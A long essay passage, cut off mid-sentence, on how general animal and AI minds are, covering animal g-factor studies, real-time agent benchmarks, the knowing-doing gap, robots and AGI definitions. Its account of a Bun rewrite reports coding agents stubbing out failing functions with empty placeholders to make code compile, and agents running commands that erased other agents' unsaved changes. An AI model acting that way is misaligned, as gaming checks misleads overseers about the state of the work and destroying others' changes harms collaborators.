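A koala's narrow diet arguably doesn't show that its mind is narrow, because it still has to climb, find a mate and avoid dogs. However, an animal can also cope with many situations by having a separate inborn solution for each. According to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), natural selection should favour such solutions when a problem stays the same for many generations, because an inborn response usually solves it quickly and with little effort. General intelligence should evolve where conditions are unpredictable, because it can deal with new problems, though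 only through slow and effortful learning. Birds that store food can have an excellent memory for places without being unusually clever at anything else.

The evolutionary argument is only partly right, because an animal's surroundings change in some ways and stay the same in others. We should therefore expect a mixture of flexible and fixed abilities. Burkart and colleagues think the evidence best supports such a mixture in the minds of humans and other vertebrates, with proportions that vary widely between species.

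A completely general mind would have trouble surviving because it would have to pick out what matters from everything it senses and choose among an enormous number of possible actions, all quickly enough to escape predators. Inborn biases help. An animal may notice small red things that could be berries when it is hungry, and dark hiding places when a hawk appears. Animals also learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers.

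If generality is the ability to learn, acting in real time is weak evidence that animals are general. A ready-made response works best when time is short, so the pressure to act quickly favours fixed responses. But a fast response isn't always inborn. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't. Burkart and colleagues therefore recommend looking for skills that vary between individuals or groups, since these are more likely to be learned.

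### Insects

Insects are the hardest case for the view that animals are general, because they act in the same physical world as mice but have a reputation for blind routine. Male jewel beetles have courted beer bottles, apparently because the brown, shiny, dimpled surface resembles a female's wing covers. This was a bad prediction, but the cue had worked well until people started throwing bottles away. Humans make similar mistakes. Our liking for sweet and fatty food, for example, also evolved in an environment where it did less harm. A person can learn from a doctor that this liking is a poor guide to what to eat, but these observations don't show whether a beetle could learn to leave bottles alone.

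The classic example of rigidity is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which leaves paralysed prey in a burrow for its larvae to eat. In the usual story, the wasp puts its prey down at the entrance and goes in to check the burrow. If an experimenter moves the prey a few centimetres while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, however many times the experimenter moves the prey. Burkart and colleagues give a similar version as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but isn't flexible.

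The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story to observations that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre published in 1879. Keijzer argued in 2013 that the evidence had always been mixed, and that digger wasps do not typically repeat the behaviour endlessly. Checking again may also make sense, because in the wild, prey that has moved could mean that another animal has been at the burrow.

Experiments with bumblebees have found more flexibility than the wasp story suggests. In 2017 Olli Loukola's team trained bumblebees to roll a small ball to a target for sugar water, which bees don't do in the wild. Other bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls. When their turn came, they tended to use the nearest ball, even if it was a different colour from the one they had seen moved. They had apparently learned what the ball was for rather than copying the exact movements.

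Inborn routines count towards an insect's range of action but not its ability to learn. The wasp and bee examples provide little evidence about that ability, because an animal can follow a fixed routine in one task and still be flexible in others. A better test would give the same animals many unfamiliar tasks.

### Do animals have a general factor?

Researchers have tested mostly mice and primates on sets of several tasks, usually to look for a *g* factor like the one that psychologists found in people. The standard set for mice has five tasks, including telling odours apart and finding the way through a maze. Burkart and colleagues report that in rodents *g* typically accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in performance, compared with about 40% in humans. Mice with higher scores also do better on tests of reasoning, such as working out by elimination what a new item means. In one study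 of 43 mice, *g* didn't simply reflect fear, general activity or keener senses.

The results for other animals are less consistent. This selection from the review includes some of the negative ones:

| Animals | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 mice (2003) | 5 | general factor, 38% of variation |
| 60 mice (2003) | 6, plus control tests | no general factor; largest factor 19% |
| 30 rhesus macaques (1997) | 6 | general factor, 48% of variation |
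| 99 chimpanzees (2014) | 13 | general factor, about half heritable |
| 23 great apes from four species (2012) | 8 | no general factor |
| 99 primates from seven species (2012) | 17 | no general factor |

The evidence from birds is also mixed. Researchers have found *g* in most of the species they have tested, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, but two factors were needed to explain the results for song sparrows.

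In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) collected 555 correlations between pairs of abilities and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). At that average, an animal's score on one task accounts for about 3% of the variation in its score on another. They describe the result as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

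This seems to contradict the figure of 30% to 40%, but the two are compatible. If every pair of $k$ tasks has the same correlation $r$, the largest factor's share of the variation is

$$\text{share} = r + \frac{1-r}{k}$$

| Correlation between tasks | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.185 | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 46% | 43% |

With five tasks, a weak average correlation of 0.185 is enough for one factor to account for 35% of the variation. Even unrelated tasks would give 20%. The similar percentages for mice and humans can therefore be misleading, because a human test with more tasks needs a stronger correlation to reach the same percentage. With ten tasks, the average correlation must be about 0.33 to reach 40%.

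The correlations could also be low because the tests are imprecise. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023) notes that researchers often don't know whether the same animals would score similarly if tested again. If half of the variation in each score were random error, a true correlation of 0.37 would show up as 0.185.

Even a perfectly measured *g* factor wouldn't show how general a species is. If all members of a species mastered the same fifty tasks equally well, there would be no differences between individuals, and therefore no *g*. A species with only two skills could have a strong *g* if healthy individuals did better at both. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, make a related objection to the review, calling general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive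 trait". Buskell (2017), in *Domains of generality*, adds that the review uses the term in several senses that aren't equivalent.

### Do species differ in intelligence?

Comparisons between species are more relevant to the claim that animals differ in intelligence rather than generality. Burkart and colleagues describe a 2006 analysis by Robert Deaner's team that combined results from nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the groups' rankings and correlated strongly with brain size, with great apes at the top. This suggests that some primates are better than others at physical problems in general, not just those their way of life requires them to solve.

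The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in the 1980s that there was no good evidence of any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. An animal can fail a test because it is frightened, isn't hungry or can't handle the equipment. Macphail called these contextual variables and thought researchers should rule them out before concluding that one species is more intelligent than another.

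Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, reviewed the evidence for Macphail's hypothesis and accepted half of it. They found no differences in kind among non-human vertebrates but argued that there are differences of degree, mainly in how much a researcher has to allow for contextual variables.

The absence of differences in kind fits the claim that vertebrates are about equally general. But the difference of degree could be a difference in generality. Suppose two species can both learn to choose the odd one out of three objects. One does so with any objects in any room, while the other needs familiar objects, a quiet room and a particular food as the reward. The first species can use the ability in far more situations.

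### Humans and chimpanzees

The dispute is sharpest over how much more general humans are than chimpanzees. Those who think humans are much more general point to the variety of things people have learned to do without any instinct for them, such as building skyscrapers and working out special relativity. They argue that this is possible because very different tasks have a lot in common. Sailing a ship and forging a sword, for example, both require correcting one's movements in real time and combining small steps into longer plans. If the human brain is better at these things, humans will be better at both tasks and at many others.

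But chimpanzees also correct their movements and plan several steps ahead. Someone who thinks humans differ from chimpanzees only in being more intelligent can accept this whole explanation and say that humans do the same things better.

Improving skill can also increase breadth. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about 12% of the time, while someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it about 82% of the time. If thousands of tasks have this structure, a modest gain in reliability makes thousands of new tasks possible. We might call that more intelligence if we are describing the steps, or more generality if we are describing the tasks.

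In 2007, Esther Herrmann's team gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks involved keeping track of hidden objects, comparing quantities and understanding cause and effect. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, following someone's gaze and communicating by pointing. According to Burkart and colleagues, the children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks and better than the orangutans, but the children did better than both apes on the social tasks.

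The children therefore had an advantage in only some kinds of task, whereas we might expect an advantage in all of them if humans simply had more of a single general ability. But the children were very young, and children go on to learn things that no chimpanzee will, such as algebra. The social tasks may also have favoured the children, because a member of their own species did the demonstrating and pointing.

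The result fits the idea that humans pulled ahead by learning from each other. The person who proposed that humans are hardly more general than chimpanzees later conceded that cumulative culture could be an exception. On this view, generality jumped when brains evolved and let individuals learn within a lifetime, and again when cumulative culture began. It also allows for further jumps that humans haven't made.

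Chimpanzees learn from each other too, so the important difference may be how much survives from one generation to the next. Suppose that each generation invents 10 useful techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. Its stock of techniques eventually levels off:

| Share passed on | Techniques known in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 1,000 |

These populations are equally inventive, but the last knows fifty times as many techniques as the first. A fairly small improvement in teaching or imitation could therefore have made humans far more general without a comparable change in how well each person thinks.

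However, this also makes it less clear what is general. A person who grew up alone would have a human brain but know almost none of those techniques. If generality means range of action, most of human generality belongs to people together with their culture. If it means the ability to learn, the person who grew up alone may still be very general, since they could have learned the techniques from others.

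### Scaling up a mouse

People who think that animals are already general sometimes argue that if engineers could build an artificial mouse mind, it would probably be easy to scale it up to human level and beyond, because a mouse brain has much the same design as a human brain and is just smaller. On this view, a mouse differs from a human roughly as a small language model differs from a larger one with the same design.

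The link between brain size and performance in primates gives some support to the idea that larger brains are more capable, and a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. But size can't be the whole explanation, because an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's and elephants haven't developed writing. Burkart and colleagues note that larger brains also take longer to mature, so a scaled-up mouse might need a longer childhood as well as more neurons. It would probably also need something like a culture, though engineers could let it learn from ours.

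Inborn biases are another problem. A mouse's brain has inborn preferences about what to notice, fear and want that suit the life of a mouse. Making the brain a thousand times larger wouldn't necessarily give it an interest in mathematics or in listening to a teacher. Engineers would also have to work out which biases a human child has and add them.

Even if the scaling worked, it would show that the design is general, not that the mouse is, just as AlphaZero's training method is more general than the chess program it produces. If a general design were enough to make a system general, a tiny language model that can barely finish a sentence would be as general as the largest model with the same design. Some people who separate the two axes may accept this, but they would then be using "general" to describe what a system could become rather than what it can do, predict or learn now.

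In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy compared language models to ghosts rather than animals. He said evolution builds a great deal into an animal before it is born, which is why a newborn zebra can soon run after its mother. Language models get their abilities by imitating text that people have put on the internet.

His contrast suggests that a mouse is a less simple starting point than it seems, because an engineer building one would have to reproduce the results of evolution as well as the way a mouse learns. He regards pre-training as a crude substitute for evolution, since it also gives a system a lot of knowledge before it starts work. But a mouse inherits knowledge about moving and surviving, while a language model starts with knowledge about what people write. Whether human text limits how good a model's predictions can become is a separate question.

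### Animal tests for AI systems

Animals and AI systems are hard to compare when they take different tests. The Animal-AI environment, a simulated 3D arena, makes comparison easier by giving AI agents tasks based on research into animal cognition. An agent has to reach food, for example by going around a transparent wall or remembering where the food was before it disappeared from view. Researchers used the environment for a competition in 2019.

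In a later study, published in 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris's team gave some of the same tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared their results with those of 30 AI agents from the competition. Children and agents did about equally well at simple navigation, and both did badly at using tools. The children did much better at taking detours and keeping track of hidden food. Although the agents had trained in the arena, they could not reliably solve problems that many animals can.

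In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf's team connected language models to the arena without training them for it. The models completed some of the tasks, but children still did better. The agents dated from 2019 and the language models from 2024, so both comparisons, like the early ARC-AGI-3 scores, are poor evidence of what current systems can do.

The arena is also easier to use for comparing AI systems with children than with animals. A child can look at a screen and press keys, but a mouse can't, so researchers have to compare the agents with mice that did a similar task in a real maze. Those mice are hungry, can smell the food and may be afraid of the experimenter. None of this is true of an agent in the arena, so a difference in scores could come from the contextual variables that worried Macphail.

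## Language models as agents and under time pressure

People who think a mouse is more general than a language model usually give two reasons, that the model can only write and that it is too slow. Each reason needs its own evidence.

### How text becomes action

To let a language model act, a developer gives it a list of tools, such as web search or a command line, and explains how to request each one. When the model writes a request, the scaffolding around it carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a request.

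Suppose someone asks a model why a program keeps crashing. It might request the error log, read that a file is missing, search for the file, and write a command that moves it to the right folder. The model's way of choosing these steps is a policy in Zhu's sense, with pieces of text as its actions. The model keeps no record from one step to the next, a limitation that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a lack of state between calls. The scaffolding therefore has to pass back any earlier information the next step requires.

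In May 2026, loops of this kind rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the resulting mistakes. He estimated that a small team would need a year. In 11 days, copies of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had not yet released, produced a version that passed Bun's tests on all six types of computer.

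Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern, then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code, two others saw only the change and looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The first full draft had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the next loop used as its task list. A later loop did the same with failing tests. The number of test files that failed on the project's servers fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

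Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and had Claude edit the loops when something went wrong. At one stage, for example, the agents made the code compile by replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account isn't an independent test. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Anthropic reports that its developers moved 10 code packages to new languages in one month.

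The Bun port is strong evidence that a system acting through text can have many options. But Bun has tests with about a million individual checks, so the agents could find out whether their code worked. They could also think for as long as they needed, because code doesn't usually change by itself.

The one exception came early on, when some agents ran commands that hid or erased other agents' unsaved changes. Sumner solved this by banning the commands, which made the environment more predictable but didn't make the agents better at coping with change.

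### When the clock runs

Video games can show how language models perform when the situation keeps changing while they choose an action. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) gave models ten games from the 1990s, including Doom II and Kirby's Dream Land, and kept the names of three secret. The models saw only the screen and a basic description of the aims and controls. A program compared the screen with checkpoints from recorded walkthroughs to estimate how much of each game a model completed. The situation had often changed by the time a model chose a button, so a Lite version pauses the game while the model chooses.

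The best models completed an average of 0.48% of the games in real time and 1.6% in the Lite version, which pauses the game while the model thinks. Pausing may have made no measurable difference, because the two averages cover different sets of games. The 0.48% comes from a single checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, worth 4.8% of that game, averaged over ten games. The Lite version has three games, so the same checkpoint would give an average of 1.6%. These models from early 2025 probably had other problems that extra time couldn't fix.

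*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* isolated the effect of time with simpler games, in which an agent crosses a busy road, steers a growing snake or cooks with a partner. The game moves on after the model has written a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen an action. When the limit fell from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000, the average score of an agent that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that gave only short answers acted in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

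The researchers' own design, AgileThinker, ran two models at once. One kept planning, while the other read the unfinished plan and chose each move within the time limit. As that limit tightened, AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

Later experiments tested much stronger models. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) introduced 100 small games that can run at normal speed, run slowly or pause. The agent receives screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. In one game, it has to enter a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys drift around.

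| How the games ran | Share that GPT-6 Astra passed |
|---|---|
| At normal speed | 9% |
| At normal speed, with permission to write and run code | 31% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model chose an action | 75% |

Speed was the main obstacle for Astra, although it failed a quarter of the games even when the games paused. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5% at normal speed. These figures probably understate what the models could do in everyday real-time tasks, because they come from the hardest version of each game and the designers tried to find and remove shortcuts, such as motion that repeats predictably.

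The gain from writing code is especially relevant to generality because a slow system can act quickly by building a fast one. Astra, for example, wrote scripts that found the moving keys in the image and clicked them within 200 milliseconds.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) compared models with people on 50 timed tasks. Thirty took place on imitation websites, such as winning an auction before bidding closed, and 20 were games. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52.2% of the web tasks, compared with 7.3% for people. People did better in the games, succeeding 72.0% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best model.

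The 27 participants acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. Their speed helped people dodge obstacles, but on the websites they also had to read unfamiliar rules before time ran out, which models do much faster. Language models therefore do badly in real time when a task requires many quick reactions, but can do better than people when most of the available time is spent reading.

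A much less capable system can also win by being fast. In 2026, *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* compared a tiny network that answers in 29 milliseconds with language models that took 0.6 to 27 seconds. Each decision covered more than half a second of play, to reduce the network's advantage. The network still scored 10 kills, while the best language model scored 5. The language models were mostly small or old, and the network can only play Doom, so the result is evidence about competence in one domain, not breadth.

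### Why longer reasoning helps and hurts

A language model writes one token at a time. Writing out intermediate steps lets it use earlier results in later ones, as people do when they multiply large numbers on paper. But each token takes time, and the situation may change before the model finishes. In *OmniGameArena* (2026), players made about 42 moves per game when the game paused for them and about 18 when their thinking time counted.

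Tang and colleagues calculate the delay with a "token clock", so that the result doesn't depend on how fast a particular company's computers are:

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{Bf}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the model writes before it acts, $f$ is the number of screenshots per second, and $B$ is the number of tokens the model can write between screenshots. With $B$ set to 64 and $f$ set to 1, the model takes 1 second to write 64 tokens and 10 seconds to write 640.

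With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 succeeded at 70% of the tasks when the clock paused, 30% on the token clock and 14% when its computing time counted. Removing delays in the company's servers would therefore recover only part of the loss if the model still wrote 64 tokens a second. More reasoning effort helped all six models in this comparison when the clock paused, but had mixed effects when the clock ran.

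For example, suppose a model is more likely to choose the right action if it writes more, but each second brings some chance that the situation changes and makes its choice useless.

| Tokens written | Seconds | Chance that the reasoning is right | Chance of success if 10% of situations change each second | Chance of success if 1% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 256 | 4 | 80% | 52% | 77% |
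| 1,024 | 16 | 95% | 18% | 81% |

Reasoning the longest works best in the calm environment and worst in the fast one. An agent that always thinks for the same length of time will do badly in one of them, so an agent needs to judge how much time it has to think.

Schneider and colleagues found that models can learn to do this. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play Frogger and Snake. When it trained only on games that paused while it reasoned, it lost at least 97% of its reward under the greatest time pressure. They then trained it on games that kept running while it reasoned. At first it could write 1,600 tokens before the game advanced, and the researchers cut this limit by about a fifth every 40 training steps until it reached the target, which was 50 tokens in the hardest setting. The model also received each new state of the game while it was still reasoning, so it could revise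 its choice before acting.

At 50 tokens per step in Snake, this training raised the model's reward from 0.02 to 0.85 on tasks it had practised, and from 0.01 to 0.60 on one it hadn't. The model also did better than a version trained to act without reasoning. At least some of language models' trouble with deadlines therefore comes from training in environments that have none. But the experiment covers only two simple games and measures time in tokens instead of seconds.

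### Knowing and doing

Extra time doesn't help if a model works out the right action and then takes a different one, a failure researchers call the knowing-doing gap. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it with a game in which a model has 50 button presses to collect as much reward as possible. Each of several buttons gives a random reward around its own hidden average, so the model needs to try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting too many presses on bad ones.

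A well-known rule for this problem, called upper confidence bound, gives each button a score. In its standard form the score is

$$\text{score}_a = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}}$$

Here $\bar r_a$ is the average reward from button $a$ so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. After 20 presses, a button with an average of 0.6 from 16 presses scores about 1.21, while one with an average of 0.4 from 4 presses scores about 1.62, so the rule picks the second button. The bonus for an untried button is infinite, so the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

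Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. The model's reasoning gave the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

The model seems to fail mainly because it explores too little. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the rule. Reinforcement learning also made smaller Gemma models try more of the buttons.

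Newer experiments still find a gap between reasoning and action, but they test different models in different ways. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a version with three buttons and found that when Qwen 2.5 7B reasoned correctly, it acted on that reasoning 41.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% after further training. However, these small models reasoned correctly in fewer than a fifth of the steps, so incorrect reasoning was a larger problem than failure to act on correct reasoning.

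*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) provides stronger evidence, as it tested models with factual questions about the same situations in which they had to act. The gap between knowing and doing was the largest source of error for every strong system in the study, including a reasoning model. In simulated household tasks, one model, JEV, could describe the situation almost perfectly, yet telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points. No amount of extra facts could produce that improvement. The gap had several causes, including distraction by irrelevant details and failure to combine facts that the model knew separately.

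*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an even simpler failure. In a small grid world, a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. The paper gives only three such examples, which show that the failure can happen but don't establish how common it is.

These results make it risky to infer from a model's correct explanations that it can act competently across a wide range of tasks. They don't refute the prediction view, which doesn't require a good predictor to act well.

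*Agentic Large Language Models* suggests getting around the gap by having another program carry out the method the model has written. In the button game, a short script could calculate the scores and press the highest-scoring button every time. Astra's scripts helped it with moving keys in this way, but the approach works only if someone can write the right response as a program.

### Robots built on language models

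A robot arm usually can't wait several seconds for its next instruction. In *Ultra Instinct*, the roboticist Eric Jang estimates that people decide where to look and where to put their hands and feet about 10 times a second, while chatbots make one or two decisions a second. At that rate, a robot reaching for a cup would get one new instruction for every five to ten corrections a person makes.

Many developers therefore divide the work between two networks. A large one, built on a language model that can also process images, interprets the instruction and the scene. It passes the current goal to a smaller network, which combines that goal with the latest camera image and joint positions to produce movements. The smaller network keeps producing movements based on the most recent goal until a new one arrives.

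Suppose someone asks the robot to pick up a cup and then accidentally nudges the cup. The aim is still correct, so the small network only has to adjust the arm. But if the person picks up the cup to drink from it, the small network may keep moving the arm toward it until the large network updates the aim. The design works well when aims stay valid for longer than individual movements last. AgileThinker, in which one model plans and the other moves, relies on the same condition.

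Helix, which the robot company Figure described in February 2025, uses this design. Its large network updates 7 to 9 times a second, while its small one sends 200 commands a second, or roughly 25 for each update. π0.5, a 2025 model from the company Physical Intelligence, instead produces movements in batches. The same model first writes a short instruction for itself, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces about a second of movement at once.

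Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The robot could do multi-step jobs, such as tidying a kitchen or a bedroom, but it made mistakes in choosing what to do next and in moving. This is better evidence of breadth than success in a familiar laboratory, though the developer ran the tests itself and household tidying is a small part of what people do with their hands.

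If a whole mouse counts as one system, so should a whole robot in which a language model instructs a fast network that controls the robot's actions. A mouse's spinal cord controls some reflexes without waiting for its brain, but people don't conclude that the brain can't act. The fast network's role is likewise no reason to conclude that the language model only produces instructions.

### Are language models already general?

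Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", once people make fair comparisons and stop favouring humans (as reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). According to *Turing cycles* (2026), they start from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as human in conversation, then add that AI can now do many of the clever things people do and that the best systems aren't limited to one kind of problem.

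*Turing cycles* objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Many people use the second term for a system that could do nearly all human work, which requires more than general intelligence. Another critic objects to comparing people and language models only by their outputs, because the concept of intelligence comes from studying people, while engineers designed language models to predict tokens.

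The strength of that second objection depends on the definition of generality. How a system came to produce its outputs matters a great deal if generality is the ability to learn, as Chollet argues, but not if it is range of action or quality of prediction.

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the answer to whether AI has reached human-level intelligence could be yes or no, and they list several things the question might mean. It might mean that AI has whatever combination of abilities allowed humans to build a civilisation, or only that people now argue seriously about whether humans or AIs are smarter. They compare this with chess, where nobody could name the day computers reached human level, but that day had clearly passed once computers could easily beat the world champion. In mid-2025 they placed AI about halfway between being clearly less intelligent than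 people and being more intelligent at some tasks but less intelligent at others.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng takes a position between the two in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He thinks language models are far more general than earlier programs that could only predict house prices or play Go, because the public web covers so many subjects, but much less general than people. To improve a model in one area of medicine or finance, developers may have to find, clean and rewrite large amounts of text on it. To teach a model to use a browser, they may build many simulated websites for it to practise on. People can adapt to a wider range of tasks with far less text and practice.

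One of Ng's examples, that language models struggled to use simple websites reliably, is out of date, because GPT-6 Astra did much better than people at the timed web tasks in *Realtime-Bench*. However, his main argument concerns how models acquire such skills. If Astra became good at websites through long practice on simulated ones, it has a wider range of action, but its success doesn't show that it learns as readily as a person. Researchers could test that by giving models and people the same amount of practice with a new kind of software and comparing how much each improved.

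## What the choice of definition does to AGI tests and forecasts

Anyone who builds a test for AGI, or asks forecasters when it will arrive, has to decide what a system must be able to do to count as AGI. Demis Hassabis has said the system should be able to do nearly any cognitive task that humans can. Goldfeder and colleagues object that this seems to leave out physical tasks such as walking. Several of the best-known definitions also leave these out, at least in part.

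### Scales that count tasks

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris, defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target standard (quoted in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025). A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Physical skills make a system more general but aren't required.

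The framework grades performance separately from generality. A "competent" system matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. AlphaGo counts as virtuoso but narrow, while the language models of about 2024 were general but only "emerging", the lowest grade for AI. The framework treats learning as one task among many, so it doesn't define generality as the ability to learn.

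Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a finer scale, which starts at G.0 for systems that can't do any task:

| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | one task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | several kinds of task that use different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
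| G.4 | most kinds of human cognitive task | – |
| G.5 | all human cognitive tasks | – |

They put most of what the action view calls generality on a separate scale, efficacy. It combines how much an agent can change its environment with the kind of environment, which may be simulated, physical, or one that the agent can influence only through people. They suggest empowerment as a measure of part of it. They rate the Waymo car 4 out of 5 for efficacy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3, although Claude is the more general of the two.

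Under this arrangement, a tool such as a browser can give a model more influence without making it more general. ChatGPT-3.5, which had no tools, scores 2 for efficacy and Claude, which had tools, scores 3, but both are rated G.3 for generality.

But the scale treats physical tasks inconsistently. The Waymo car gets its G.2 rating for driving, while the top two levels mention only cognitive tasks. A mouse would be hard to place, as would a robot that could cook, lay bricks and mend a roof but couldn't write a letter.

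Average performance, from which Dhar and colleagues start, neither includes nor excludes physical tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s score on task $t$, between 0 and 1, and $Q$ is the probability of each task. Suppose a model scores 0.95 on every written task and 0 on every task that needs a robot. If one task in 20 needs a robot, the model's generality is about 0.90. If half do, it is about 0.48. The two results differ only because $Q$ differs.

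Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on many tasks supports better predictions about new ones. In their theorem, the bound on the prediction error shrinks by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ tasks, so with 100 tasks it would be about a tenth as large as with one. This requires the new tasks to come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so even ten thousand written tests would be poor evidence about performance on robotics tasks.

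*Physical AI* (2026) defines the breadth of "Physical AGI" as the range of physical conditions in which a system acts effectively, including different objects, tools, scenes and bodies. A physical AGI also has to extend its skills beyond the conditions it was prepared for, and it uses action to gain knowledge for later tasks. This definition is close to the action view, with some of the learning view added.

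### Tests that come from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from human intelligence tests. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

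Ten broad abilities contribute up to 10% each to an "AGI score", and 100% counts as AGI:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
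| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

General knowledge and speed therefore have equal weight, and action has no category of its own. The items closest to action are two tests of reaction time and one of moving a pointer, at 1% each under speed, and planning, at 1% under reasoning, so action has at most 4% of the total. Learning has more weight, with 10% for storing new memories and 1% for working out unstated rules from feedback. Prediction has no separate weight, but some knowledge questions require it, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete.

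A third of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing. GPT-4 scored 0 on both because the version tested couldn't perceive images or sound. So the score depends partly on a model's interface, even though Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators.

These scores are also out of date as a description of what AI can do. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, though GPT-5 was by then a year old.

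Leaving out motor skills is understandable, since a person who becomes paralysed doesn't become less intelligent. But a system that can't pick up a cup with a working robot arm lacks an ability. Psychologists working in the same tradition have also treated the control of movement as an ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with 16 broad abilities, including six physical or sensory ones that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped.

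Other researchers started from the same theory and made the opposite choice. The generality score in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) is

$$G = 0.5\,\bar g_{\text{cognitive}} + 0.5\,g_{\text{sensorimotor}}$$

where $\bar g_{\text{cognitive}}$ is the average over four kinds of reasoning and $g_{\text{sensorimotor}}$ measures sensing and moving. A perfect reasoner with no sensorimotor ability would get 50%. It could get 100% from Hendrycks and colleagues.

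The method of averaging matters as well as the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with nothing for long-term memory storage, and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under different ways of combining the ten scores. A standard family of averages for this purpose is

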